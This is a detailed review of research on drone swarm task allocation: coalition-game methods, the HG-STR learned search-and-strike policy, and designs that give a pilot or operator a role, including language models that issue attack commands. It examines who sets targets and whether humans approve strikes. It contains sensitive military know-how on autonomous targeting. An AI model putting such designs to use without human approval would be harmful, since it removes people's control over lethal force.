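A coalition's value is the score it earns at its target. A drone's contribution is the coalition's value with that drone minus its value without it. A drone switches coalitions if it would contribute more to the new one. The outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) when no drone can increase its contribution by switching alone.

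Suppose target A needs 5 units of a resource and target B needs 4. Drone 1 carries 3 units and drones 2, 3 and 4 carry 2 each, so no drone can meet either need alone. Each needed unit scores 12 points at A and 5 at B, and each surplus unit subtracts 1 point.

| | Group at A | Group at B | Value of A | Value of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 60 − 2 = 58 | 10 | 68 |
| After drone 3 switches | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

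Drone 3 adds only surplus at A, so its contribution there is −2, while at B it would contribute 10. Switching raises both its own contribution and the total by 12, because no other group changes. Game theorists call this a potential game, since a drone's gain from switching equals the change in the total. Every switch under this rule raises the total, and there are finitely many ways to group the drones, so the switching must end.

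A stable grouping may not be the best one. If drones 2, 3 and 4 are at A and drone 1 is at B, the total is 59 + 15 = 74. No drone gains by moving alone, but the best grouping totals 80.

Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017), in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, prove more for a simpler case. Their drones are identical, and each prefers a smaller group to a larger one at the same task. A swarm of n such drones reaches a stable grouping within n(n + 1)/2 decisions, or 78 for twelve drones. If an extra member never lowers a group's combined score, the total score across all groups is at least half the best possible. The model considers only the number of drones in a group, which is not enough when they carry different payloads.

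### Jiang and colleagues' model

Jiang Bin, Ma Yajie and Xue Shuxin work at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Jiang and Ma used a potential game to reassign tasks in *Task allocation and reallocation for heterogeneous multiagent systems based on potential game* (2022), written with Ju Kai and Mao Zehui. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues give the drones two kinds of ability. The first is consumable resources for tasks such as attack or rescue, which run down with use. The second is abilities that aren't used up, such as collecting a type of data, which a drone either has or lacks.

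#### Timing and energy

Each target becomes available at a set time and has a latest start time, after which the task fails. Work begins only when the last member of the coalition has arrived. If a target becomes available at 24 seconds and its three drones arrive at 20, 26 and 31 seconds, work starts at 31 seconds and the first drone hovers for 11 seconds. A drone that brings needed resources can therefore have a negative contribution by making the whole group late.

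The energy model covers flight and hovering but leaves out radio, which uses far less energy. Each drone accelerates at a constant rate, cruises at top speed if the distance is long enough, and brakes to a stop above the target, where it hovers while it waits and works. With the article's figures, hovering takes about 247 watts and cruising at 20 metres per second takes about 264, so waiting for a late member uses almost as much energy as flying for the same time.

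The time spent at a target is a fixed period for the consumable task plus a data transmission time that falls as more capable drones join. The model only adds these two times. Nothing in the collected data can stop the consumable task from going ahead.

#### The score

The value of a coalition is

R = (K·I − P·O) × e^(−λt) − wE,

where I lists the needed resources that the group supplies and K gives the weight of each. O is the surplus, t is the delay after the target opens, E is the group's energy use, and P, λ and w are constants. The published formula lacks the minus sign before λ. With λ = 0.1, as in the tests, a ten-second delay would then multiply the bracket by 2.7, although the text describes a decay. With the minus sign, the same delay cuts it to 37 per cent.

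The rule credits a group for each needed unit it can supply, even if it cannot supply them all, so it can send a coalition that is too small. A stricter design would set a minimum. *A Vision-Driven Evolutionary Game Framework for Distributed Task Allocation* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, sets one for the number of participants.

### How the drones form groups before the mission

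The pre-allocation method first assigns each drone at random to a target it can reach before the latest start time, or to none. The program then repeatedly picks a drone and an alternative at random, and moves the drone if its contribution would rise. Jiang and colleagues chose this rule over the "Pareto order", which allows a move only if no member of either group would be worse off. They argue that the stricter rule blocks too many moves and tends to produce poor plans. *Hybrid task assignment algorithm for multi-unmanned aerial vehicles in unbalanced scenarios* (Chang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also lets drones switch according to the total, after clustering the tasks.

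When the total stops rising, the program saves the plan and forces two drones from different groups to trade places, favouring those that contribute least. The drones then resume switching groups, and the program keeps whichever stable plan scores higher. In the example stuck at 74, trading drones 1 and 2 lowers the total to 68. Drone 3 then moves to B, and the total reaches 80.

The method is distributed in that each drone judges a move by its own contribution. But choosing which drones to trade requires every drone's contribution, and the article does not explain how the drones would agree on whose turn it is. Jang and colleagues provide a procedure for reaching agreement. Each drone keeps its own copy of the full grouping, with a count of the changes made to it, and adopts a neighbour's copy if the neighbour's count is higher, with a random number to break ties.

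#### Results without faults

The main test has twelve drones and three targets in a one-kilometre square. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible groupings, and checking them all took more than 1,300 seconds. The best plan leaves three drones idle.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method over 50 runs with a grey wolf algorithm (a heuristic related to the wolf pack method), particle swarm optimization and an earlier coalition game for jamming drones. All four found the best plan at least once, but the new method had the highest average. With 16 drones, it averaged 95.98 per cent of the benchmark and took at most 3.5 seconds. With 12 drones and two to eight targets, it stayed above 93 per cent.

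In the tests with more than twelve drones and those that vary the number of targets, the benchmark is only the best result that any of the four methods found. The true optimum may be higher, so these percentages may overstate the method's performance.

### Reallocation after a fault

When a drone fails, the program first works out the positions and speeds of the others. It then excludes from the reallocation any coalition whose members are all working and have all reached their target, along with that target. All other drones and targets take part, including coalitions still on their way to targets that the fault did not affect.

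The program removes the failed drone from the old plan and applies the same switching rule from there. To save time, it replaces the detailed flight-energy calculation with straight-line distance. The arrival formulas use each drone's speed but not its direction, so they leave out the time a drone needs to turn around when it switches to a target behind it.

Jiang and colleagues tested three faults, all starting from a plan with three drones at each target and drones 1, 2 and 8 idle:

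| Drone lost | Response | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 12, assigned to target 3, at 0 s | Idle drone 2 joins target 3 | Target 3: +14.17%; total: +3.41% |
| Drone 9, assigned to target 3, at 8 s | Drone 6 leaves target 2 for target 3 | Target 2: −23.85%; target 3: +51.51%; total: +2.79% |
| Drone 7, assigned to target 2, at 15 s | No change | None |

The percentages compare the new plan with the old one, presumably without the failed drone. In all three cases the method matched the total found by checking every possibility and took 0.03 seconds on average. Simulated annealing and a version that started from a random plan were slower.

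In the second case, Target 2 had lost nothing, but it gave up a third of its coalition for an overall gain of less than 3 per cent, while three drones sat idle. Target 3 is near the middle of the map, and by the article's flight figures a stationary drone anywhere in the square could still have reached it before the latest start. The cause must therefore be the score rather than a lack of time, whether through the resources each drone carried, the delay or the energy. The article does not list the weights it used, so a reader cannot tell which of these was decisive.

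In the third case, target 2 continues with two drones. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the time window and the energy needed to send another.

### Can a fault cause the swarm to drop a target?

No target is left abandoned at the end of any of the three tests. In the first, the only change is which drone attacks or observes. The second also changes how fully each target's requirement is met, which matters to anyone who approved target 2 expecting three drones to go there.

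The switching rule by itself can go further. In the example with targets A and B, suppose drone 1 fails after the drones have reached the plan worth 80:

| | Group at A | Group at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 lost | 2 | 3, 4 | 24 + 20 = 44 |
| Drone 3 switches | 2, 3 | 4 | 48 + 10 = 58 |
| Drone 4 switches | 2, 3, 4 | None | 59 + 0 = 59 |

The failed drone was assigned to target A, but the swarm drops target B because drone 4 leaves B for a gain of one point.

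Jiang and colleagues' model partly guards against leaving targets without drones. If a target requires data collection, its coalition must include at least one drone able to do each type required. All three test targets had such requirements, so no valid plan could leave any of them empty. The rule does not protect a target that needs only consumable resources, such as one listed purely for attack. The published switching steps compare only contributions and do not show how they enforce the rule.

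A designer could forbid a coalition's last drone from leaving. *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2010) applies this rule to drones and other mobile devices that collect data. A device that is alone in serving its tasks stays with them, even if it could gain more elsewhere, because the network's operator wants every task served. In the example, the rule would keep drone 4 at B and lower the score by one point. In an attack mission, a commander might instead want a coalition that falls below its required strength to stand down until someone reviews it.

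### What is fixed and what the drones settle

Jang and colleagues write that the operators of a large swarm only have to provide a high-level description of the mission. In Jiang and colleagues' design, that description consists of the targets, their locations, time windows and resource requirements, and the weights in the score. The drones decide which of them go where, which stay idle and which move after a fault.

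The requirements also act partly as target values. Jiang and colleagues suggest either giving all resources equal weight or weighting each by the amount the target needs. Even with equal weights, a target with a larger requirement can absorb more drones before they count as surplus. Weighting by need also raises the score for each unit sent there. A cautious planner who overstates what a target needs could therefore draw drones away from another target without intending to prioritize one over the other.

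The method does not handle new targets, and the paper leaves changing environments, limited radio range and message delays to future work. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Coalitions* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2020) does consider new tasks. It extends CBBA to coalitions of reconnaissance and attack drones and studies the same three responses to new tasks as Buckman and colleagues: no reset, a partial reset and a full reset. Three of its four authors work at the Naval Aviation University in Yantai and the fourth at PLA Unit 91213.

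*Cooperative Combat Coalition Formation of Heterogeneous UAV Swarm* (2024) describes "target selection" as the first of three stages that the drones carry out from the bottom up. In this stage, each of Jiang and colleagues' drones picks a group to join from an existing list, but does not decide what counts as a target.

### The six questions

| Question | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Who supplies the target list? | The authors; it stays fixed during the mission |
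| Who sets the target values? | The authors, indirectly, through resource requirements and weights |
| Where does the computation of the assignment run? | On the drones by design; the tests simulate them |
| Is there an approval step? | None, either before the mission or after a fault |
| Who decides when a new target appears or a drone is lost? | After a loss, the drones, by comparing contributions; no procedure for new targets |
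| How did the authors test it? | Simulation, with repeated runs before the mission and three fault cases |

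## The HG-STR method for search and strike when communication fails

Contract nets, auctions, CBBA and coalition games all depend on messages between drones, because a drone learns that another has outbid or replaced it only when the message arrives. In *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) replace bidding with a trained neural network on each drone. The drone uses the network to choose its next action based on what it can see, what it remembers and whatever messages get through. They call the method HG-STR, for "heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning".

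The lead author, Zhang Dong of Northwestern Polytechnical University, also co-wrote the 2022 contract-net design for a swarm divided into groups. *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* published the new article online on 8 May 2026. The National Key Laboratory of Air-based Information Perception and Fusion provided part of the funding.

### How a drone chooses without bidding

Each drone maintains a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, with itself at the centre. The nodes are of three types: drones, targets and search areas. (The trade news site DroneXL, in *China drone swarm hunts through jamming* (2026), also describes radar sites and terrain as nodes, but the abstract lists only these three.)

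The graph is processed by a heterogeneous graph transformer, an architecture that Hu, Dong and colleagues published in 2020. It learns separate weights for each combination of node types and link type, so a distance of two kilometres between a drone and a target can be weighted differently from the same distance between two drones. Another learned component filters messages from other drones and gives more weight to the useful ones, which helps when few get through.

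The drone's memory is a gated recurrent unit, which updates stored numbers by the rule

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new information,

where the network works out z, between 0 and 1, each time. If a stored number is 8, the new information is 2 and z is 0.25, the memory becomes 6.5. When z is near 0, the old value stays. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, in *中國開發出無人機蜂群作戰｢團滅｣算法 6.6毫秒決策殺傷率達100%*, this lets a drone that has lost contact remember where its teammates and the enemy last were.

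Remembered positions go out of date. A minute after the last sighting, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle covering more than one square kilometre.

To choose, the drone uses a "pointer" network, which gives a score to every object now in the graph and turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The usual formula for an object with score s is eˢ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all objects. Suppose a drone knows of two search areas and one target, and then finds a second target. With invented scores, and assuming that the old scores stay the same:

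| Object | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search area 1 | 1.0 | 23% | 11% |
| Search area 2 | 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Target 1 | 2.0 | 63% | 31% |
| Target 2 | 2.5 | – | 51% |

A drone that chooses the option with the largest share would have gone to target 1 and now goes to target 2. A pointer network can choose a new object at its next decision, whereas a heuristic optimizer's string for three targets had no place for a fourth. Searching and attacking are options in the same list, so the same scores determine whether the drone keeps searching and which target it attacks.

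Once the drone has chosen an object, another part of the network sets how many resources to use on it. Zhang and colleagues call the two levels "upper-level tactical game" and "lower-level command execution". According to HK01, the drone makes both decisions itself, without a commander.

### Target values in a learned policy

This kind of trained rule, which turns a situation into an action, is called a policy. Most of the computing happens before the mission, so each decision in flight can be quick. But a policy usually lacks the guarantees that auctions and CBBA offer under their assumptions, and the abstract gives none for the quality of the plan or for agreement between drones.

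A policy also makes it harder to find out who set the target values. In Qin and colleagues' contract net, each type of task had a stated value that anyone could read and change. The scores in the table above come instead from thousands of learned weights, which reflect what the designers rewarded during training. If they rewarded speed heavily, the policy may score nearby targets higher even though nobody explicitly assigned them a higher value.

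The HG-STR abstract doesn't name the training method, but "policy network" is a term from reinforcement learning, and several of the paper's references are about that field. In *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat*, a paper from the same School of Astronautics, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that strategies learned by deep reinforcement learning are hard to interpret and trust.

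A designer can give some control back to an officer by including an importance value among the facts attached to each target node, so that the officer can raise or lower it before or during the mission. But the effect would be less predictable than in the three-drone table, where a person could calculate exactly when a higher value would change the plan. With a trained network, the officer would have to test different values in simulation, and the results might not carry over to a situation nobody had tried.

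### A target list built in flight

Most of the earlier designs start with a target list, even if drones can add to it. In HG-STR, drones choose among search areas as well as targets, and each drone adds a target to its graph when it finds the target or receives a report of it. The drones can therefore build the target list during the mission.

A neural network can allocate tasks without searching for them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), at Beihang University, published a learned allocator in *Acta Electronica Sinica* that also combines a graph with a pointer network. It matches the abilities of different machines to the needs of tasks, and can respond when a task is added or a machine fails. The abstract describes no search, so the tasks appear to come from outside the allocator. An officer could supply all of them, and the network would still assign them to machines.

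In HG-STR there may be no single list of targets to inspect, because each drone has its own graph and the graphs can differ when the radio network breaks up. Suppose drone 1 has found target X, drone 2 has found Y and Z, and the two are out of contact. An officer who can reach only drone 1 sees one target, although the swarm is acting on three.

Two drones that have lost contact can also find the same target and both attack it. Auctions and CBBA could not prevent this across a broken link either. Memory may help, since a drone that recalls a teammate heading for a target can leave that target alone, though it is still guessing what the teammate did next.

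### Identification

A drone's sensors may detect an object without identifying it. HG-STR's graph needs a type for every node before the network can process the graph, so someone or something must first decide whether an object is a target or, for instance, a farm vehicle. Zhang and colleagues do not state in their abstract whether the simulation models this step or assumes it is always correct. They mention interrupted observation, where drones lose sight of objects, but not mistaken identity, decoys or civilians.

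The omission matters more when drones build the target list than when they receive it. Suppose the search areas contain 10 real targets and 190 other objects, and recognition software correctly identifies 95 per cent of the targets but mistakes 5 per cent of the other objects for targets. On average, the drones would list 9.5 real targets and 9.5 false ones, so half the list would be wrong. A person compiling a list before the mission can also make mistakes, but there is time for someone else to check it.

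If a drone mislabels an object and then loses contact, no teammate with a better view can correct it, and memory may keep the wrong label in the graph. Better assignment doesn't help, because the policy would only send a well-suited drone to the wrong object sooner.

### What the simulations measured

The abstract gives three results, all from simulated reconnaissance and strike missions over several areas:

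| Measure | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion rate | 37.14% higher | Traditional rule-based algorithms |
| Time for one decision | Milliseconds instead of seconds | Global optimization algorithms |
| Task success rate with a very short communication radius | 94% | No comparison given |

The first two comparisons use different baselines, each fairly easy to beat on the measure chosen. Simple rules tend to be fast but produce poorer plans, while global optimizers tend to produce good plans slowly. A more useful figure would be how much completion rate HG-STR loses, relative to the optimizer, in exchange for its speed. The HG-STR abstract doesn't report this, though Liu and colleagues reported a comparable trade-off for their distributed planner.

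Other methods also produce decisions in milliseconds. Liu and colleagues' planner worked at that speed, and Li and colleagues report the same in large scenarios.

It is unclear whether the gain of 37.14 per cent is relative or in percentage points. HK01 reports a success rate of 96 per cent, which would be a relative gain of 37.14 per cent, or 26 percentage points, if the rule-based methods completed 70 per cent of the tasks. This is only a guess from the arithmetic.

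HK01 also reports that one decision takes 6.6 milliseconds. It quotes Zhang Dong as saying that older methods take several seconds, during which a drone can fly blind for nearly 600 metres. If "several" means five, the drone flies at about 120 metres per second and covers about 0.8 metres in 6.6 milliseconds.

The researchers probably didn't measure that time on a computer small enough to fly on a drone. SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) quotes them as planning "lightweight deployment and real-flight verification" on airborne computers with limited power. They also want the method to cope with delayed signals and corrupted data. Both are likely under jamming, and they are a different problem from a short communication radius.

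#### The "100 per cent kill rate"

The figure that press reports featured most prominently, a 100 per cent target destruction rate, is not in the abstract. HK01 reports that the simulated drones achieved it even with severely limited communication. This is hard to reconcile with success rates of 94 and 96 per cent. If the drones destroyed every target in every run, "success" must have required something more, such as finishing in time or searching every area. The 100 per cent figure could also come from a different test.

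Even a correct kill rate of 100 per cent would measure only the share of targets the drones hit, not what else they hit. A swarm that hits all ten targets and two other objects has a kill rate of 100 per cent, although one hit in six was a mistake. Qin and colleagues' simulation leaves out mistaken identity, so such mistakes cannot occur in it.

DroneXL dismisses the 100% figure as noise and points out that a perfect score in a simulator reflects the simulator as much as the software. That is fair, but the site goes too far in treating resistance to jamming as the real achievement, because the evidence for that also comes from simulation. The French defence site Theatrum Belli, in *Des chercheurs chinois publient un algorithme revendiquant un taux d’élimination de 100%*, notes that nobody has independently verified the results beyond the journal's peer review.

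HK01 adds that a policy trained in small scenarios also works in larger ones with more drones, without retraining. This would be an advantage, since *Multi-UAV Dynamic Task Assignment Based on Event-Triggered Graph Reinforcement Learning*, from Southeast University in Nanjing, lists poor generalization to new scenes and heavy reliance on communication as main weaknesses of learned methods. But handling more drones and more targets of a familiar kind is easier than handling an enemy who behaves in an unfamiliar way.

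### What a person could still decide

Several headlines described HG-STR as a system to "find and kill them all". The phrase comes from a Beijing-based defence expert who was describing to the *South China Morning Post* a possible future in which a swarm, cut off from human command, carries out one final order. According to Theatrum Belli, the expert had no connection with the study. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* presents the remark as a reported ability of the system, which goes further than the abstract.

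Even with that order, people would still have to define the search areas, the classes of object that count as targets, and what ends the mission, such as a time limit, a recall signal or running out of resources. The abstract does not state who sets any of these. The authors presumably set them all in the simulation, as in almost any simulation.

When drones build the target list, the officer who sets the boundary of the search area largely decides what can be attacked, as the person who writes the list does elsewhere. Every object inside the boundary that the software labels a target becomes open to attack, even though the officer has not seen it. If the officer doubles the area and objects are spread evenly, the numbers of real and false targets on the list also double. Narrower target classes could reduce errors if the recognition software can tell the classes apart.

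Designers of pointer networks often use a "mask", which sets an object's share to zero whatever its score. There is no mention of a mask in the HG-STR abstract, but one would be a convenient way to add an approval step. If HG-STR masked both targets in the table until an officer accepted them, the drone would choose between the two search areas, with shares of 62 and 38 per cent, and keep searching while it waited. This would work like the limit b₂ = 0 in the first formula.

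If new targets start out masked, a swarm that can't reach the officer can search but never attack, which defeats much of the purpose of HG-STR. If they start out unmasked, the officer can only veto attacks, and loses that power when the link fails. The officer could instead approve certain classes of target or certain areas before the link fails, but this brings back the problem of identification.

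The short communication radius in Zhang and colleagues' test appears to apply to links between drones, not to the link with an operator, so the 94 per cent result doesn't show that a swarm has to act without a person. Delay is a separate objection to involving a person, because a drone flying at 120 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres during a ten-second check. Whether this delay harms the mission depends on whether the target will still be there and whether the drone has something else to do in the meantime.

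### The six questions

| Question | Zhang and colleagues (HG-STR) | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the target list? | The drones, as they find targets; the abstract does not state who sets the search areas or target classes | The allocator receives tasks, and new ones can arrive as events; the abstract describes no search |
| Who sets the target values? | No separate values in the abstract; the trained network scores the objects | Not stated in the abstract |
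| Where does the computation of the assignment run? | On each drone by design; deployment on airborne computers is future work | Not stated in the abstract |
| Is there an approval step? | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Who decides when a new target appears or a drone is lost? | Each drone's network, from its own graph and memory | The trained network |
| How did the authors test it? | Simulation | Simulation |

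## Designs that give a commander or operator a part in assignment

The designs described so far need people to supply inputs, but none has a step where a commander or operator takes part in the assignment. Bi and colleagues don't mention an operator among the open problems in their abstract.

Some Chinese papers include a person in the assignment process. Four searches in Chinese (for operator workload in manned-unmanned teaming, "human in the loop", commander preference, and language models that read a commander's intent) found three such combat designs. Other search terms would probably find more. In one design, a pilot assigns the drones' targets and authorizes each launch. In another, a pilot chooses among computed plans. In the third, a user can add written priorities for the language model that makes the assignments.

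In manned-unmanned teaming, the crew of an aircraft directs drones flying with it. In the review *有人/无人机智能协同*, Lü, Ran and colleagues (2024) write that operators at ground stations still control most drones, and that some drones need two or more operators each. A pilot who also has to fly can't control drones that way. In another review, *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) list task planning and command decision as separate technologies. This division may help explain why so few assignment papers include a commander.

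### A pilot who assigns targets and authorizes each launch

*Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot who leads two drones against two crewed aircraft. Five of the six authors work at Beihang University and the sixth works at the aircraft maker AVIC Chengdu.

The design has no assignment algorithm. Only the pilot can allocate targets, because the drones cannot work out what a task requires. The pilot hardly needs an optimizer for two drones and two targets, which can be paired in only two ways, but would need one for ten of each.

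The pilot gives instructions in ordinary sentences. Each drone has a large language model that determines whether each instruction is meant for that drone and, if so, which of its stored behaviours matches best. The model may reply only with a number, so it has no part in choosing the target.

The second question has no "none of these" option, so the model has to match every instruction addressed to a drone with a stored behaviour, and none of those behaviours means "wait". It could match "don't attack target 2 yet" with attacking target 2 because the words are similar.

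The approval step should catch such an error. The attack behaviour has four stages: turn towards the target, track it, request authorization from the pilot, and launch. The drone leaves the third stage only when the pilot has authorized the launch. However, the language model also determines when each stage is complete, by comparing the drone's situation with a written condition. Taken literally, this means that the model determines whether the pilot has given authorization. Shi and colleagues don't describe a separate lock in ordinary code, which would be simple to add and much safer.

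The stored behaviours also have default next steps. A search ends when the drone finds a new target, and the next step is to attack. After the attack, the drone goes back to searching. Without further instructions, it would therefore find targets and request launches by itself, and the pilot would only approve or refuse each launch. This did not happen in the test, because the pilot named the target of each attack.

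According to Shi and colleagues, the pilot allocates targets because the drones can't, while the pilot's authorization is there to reduce conflict with ethical and legal rules. A better planner could remove the first reason, but the second would remain. Even so, Shi and colleagues describe fully autonomous combat aircraft as "the ultimate objective pursued by nations globally".

The experiment is a single simulated engagement, with no comparison to another method. The drones followed their instructions, and the pilot's side hit both opposing aircraft. The simulation pauses while the pilot types, ignores the language model's response time, and assumes a data link that never delays or loses a message, so it provides no evidence for the claim that the design reduces the pilot's burden. If each launch request took ten seconds to check, one request per drone would occupy the pilot for 20 seconds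 with two drones and more than three minutes with twenty.

### A pilot whose choice sets the weights

Zhang Jiandong, Ji Longmeng and colleagues (2024) give the pilot a choice of plans in *A multi/single-objective transform-based approach for combat task re-assignment*. All but one work at Northwestern Polytechnical University, and the other works at a PLA Air Force equipment office in Shenyang. Two of them, Shi Guoqing and Zhang Yaozhong, also worked on the CBBA planner for missions against radars. The test case has six fighters facing ten incoming aircraft rather than a drone swarm, but a swarm planner could handle preferences in the same way.

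In the design by Zhang Jiandong and colleagues, a multi-objective particle swarm search produces 14 plans before the mission, and the pilot picks one. The search rates each plan on two kinds of threat, one from the aircraft's relative positions and speeds and one from their relative strength, and no plan beats another on both. Zhang and colleagues justify leaving the choice to the pilot by the pilot's experience. In *Multi-UAV Cooperative Target Assignment Based on Improved NSGA-Ⅲ Algorithm*, Wang Shuangyu, Shen Qingmao and colleagues (2024) instead let the algorithm choose a "relatively optimal" strike plan from such a set.

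The pilot's choice also determines what happens later. The software assumes that the pilot wants to minimize

k₁f₁ + k₂f₂, with k₁ + k₂ = 1,

where f₁ is the positional threat and f₂ the threat from relative strength. It then looks for weights that give the chosen plan the lowest total. Zhang Jiandong and colleagues work through three of the 14 plans, with both threats rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

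| Plan chosen | f₁ | f₂ | Inferred k₁ | Inferred k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Suppose the pilot picks B. For B to beat A, 0.33k₁ must be less than 0.46k₂. For B to beat C, k₁ must be greater than k₂. Any k₁ between about 0.50 and 0.58 meets both conditions, though the other 11 plans may narrow the range. The software uses 0.51, but other values also fit the pilot's choice and might lead to a different plan later.

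A pilot may choose a plan that no weights would rank first. For example, three plans might have threats of (0, 10), (6, 5) and (10, 0). None beats another on both scores, and a pilot might well want the middle one as a compromise. But it beats the first only if 6k₁ < 5k₂, and the third only if 5k₂ < 4k₁, which cannot both be true. In such a case, Zhang Jiandong and colleagues use the weights from the nearest plan that some weights would rank first. Here that is (10, 0), so the software would prioritise reducing the second threat even though the pilot chose a compromise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest looking for other ways of weighting.

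The scores have problems too. As printed, the formula for relative strength gives the highest threat when the pilot's own aircraft is much stronger, which is presumably a mistake. The discussion also describes someone who picks plan A as caring more about relative strength, although the table puts 77 per cent of the weight on position. A pilot choosing by these two numbers would need to know which way round they were.

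#### The plan changes without another choice

In the test, one of the six fighters drops out. A contract net uses the inferred weights to reassign that fighter's two targets in under half a second, without further input from the pilot. Under plan A, an idle fighter takes both targets and nothing else changes. Under plans B and C, one other target also moves from one fighter to another. All ten targets remain covered in every case.

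Each new plan has the lowest total threat of the three under the weights that produced it. With plan A's weights, for example, the totals are 0.279, 0.324 and 0.544. This is a useful check that the software works, but it is little evidence of what pilots would choose, because the software was minimizing that total. Zhang Jiandong and colleagues also picked plans A, B and C themselves. A stronger test would be to show pilots the options after an aircraft is lost and count how often they agree with the software. Pilots might disagree with it, since someone who accepts a risk with six aircraft may be more careful with five.

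The pilot does not choose the targets, because the encoding assigns exactly one fighter to every incoming aircraft in all 14 plans. Chinese researchers study target selection separately. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2025) compare six kinds of target selection method in a review for *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, intended to support joint operations planning. They argue that targets have become too numerous and too closely connected for traditional analysis. A pilot could therefore be choosing among computed plans for targets that another program had helped to select.

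### Written instructions to a language model

The language model in Shi and colleagues' design interprets a pilot's assignment, whereas the one in *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, by Zou, Ding and colleagues, makes the assignment itself. Two of this paper's authors work at Zhejiang University and two at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu.

Every 30 seconds, the program turns the situation into text and sends it to the model, which returns a list of commands to move, attack or transport other units. The model also has a standing prompt that lists what each type of unit can do and how much it is worth. The simulated force has 335 units, most of them small drones. Any opposing unit that comes within sensor range automatically becomes a target.

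A user can add text such as "deal with these targets first" to the prompt, and can change it as the situation develops. This is easier than adjusting weights and can express conditions that a single number can't. But the model may not follow a priority written in a long prompt, whereas setting b₂ to 0 in the first formula was a constraint the solver had to satisfy. Zou and colleagues report no test of how reliably the model follows these instructions.

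The prompt also requires an explanation of the plan, which might help a supervisor. However, the template puts the explanation after the commands, and such models write from beginning to end, so the explanation may be a justification of commands the model has already produced. Zou and colleagues examined two moments from one run and found that the explanations matched the commands. This shows that the text describes the plan, but not why the model chose it.

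#### How well the model assigns

Zou and colleagues compared four language models with a trained multi-agent policy and the exact Kuhn-Munkres (Hungarian) algorithm, running each method 50 times. Kuhn-Munkres had the highest average score, 3,257, followed by OpenAI's o1-mini with 3,109. o1-mini gained slightly more from attacks, but its own losses took 655 points off its score, compared with 351 for Kuhn-Munkres. However, Kuhn-Munkres could represent only part of the problem. It could not direct the support units, which had to follow fixed routes, whereas o1-mini could direct every unit.

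The program checks each reply for five kinds of error, such as a unit that doesn't exist or coordinates off the map. In a sample of 5,000 commands, o1-mini's rate was below 1.4 per cent for every kind. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 gave values out of range in 12.6 per cent of its commands. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The program discards most faulty commands and logs them, but it changes out-of-range values to the nearest permitted ones, so a unit can carry out a command that neither a person nor the model gave.

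These checks can't detect a command that is valid but unwise. DeepSeek-V3 made few formal errors, but it often ignored nearby targets and sent units straight at the opponent's main base, with heavy losses. An approval step would help with such mistakes, but the design has none, and 30 seconds is not long to review orders for hundreds of units.

#### Language models outside combat

Civil work on language-model interfaces has paid more attention to the operator. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues aim to close an "intention-to-action gap", the error-prone step of turning a rescue objective into commands under pressure. They report a 94 per cent success rate for their framework, about the same as expert manual control. Using a language model directly succeeded in only 11 per cent of cases, so most of the improvement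 must come from the system around the model.

*A real-time decision-making method for USV swarm area coverage* describes a system for unmanned boats that also turns natural-language commands into plans. In simulated patrols around a group of islands, the system succeeded in over 80 per cent of complex tasks on average and handled over 70 per cent of unexpected events. Since it may fail to handle nearly three in ten unexpected events, a supervisor would need to know when it was having trouble, which average success rates don't show.

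### Operator workload

None of the three combat designs has a variable for the operator's workload or response time, although two are presented as reducing the burden on the person in charge. Other studies measure workload. Ji and colleagues use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which operators rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure, and report a significant reduction in workload. *Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance* compares search tasks with one or two drones and one or two ground vehicles, recording completion times and operators' own ratings. Such results could inform an assignment algorithm if it had a variable for workload or response time.

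The simplest way to give a person a part in assignment is to limit the number of attacks the planner proposes to the number the person can check. If a person needs h seconds to check an assignment and the swarm can wait T seconds, the person can check at most T/h assignments, or six when h = 10 and T = 60. A planner with this limit could propose six attacks and give the other drones other useful tasks in the meantime. Without it, the planner might propose twenty, and the person would have to rush, delay the mission or approve some of them without reading them.

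Outside China, Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, let the operator directly influence what a scheduler optimizes. They point out that designers usually choose the variables in the objective function and fix their weights in advance. Their operator states priorities explicitly, whereas Zhang Jiandong and colleagues infer them from one earlier choice. Jonathan How, a co-author of the scheduling paper, also helped develop CBBA.

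Zou and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of delay. Using GPT-3.5, they varied the time between decisions up to 500 seconds, and the average score fell steadily as the interval grew. This is a reasonable warning about slow approval, but a longer interval leaves every unit with old orders, while an approval step could hold back only new attacks and let everything else continue.

### If the person does not answer

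The three designs respond very differently to silence, although none of the papers tests a lost link to the person in charge.

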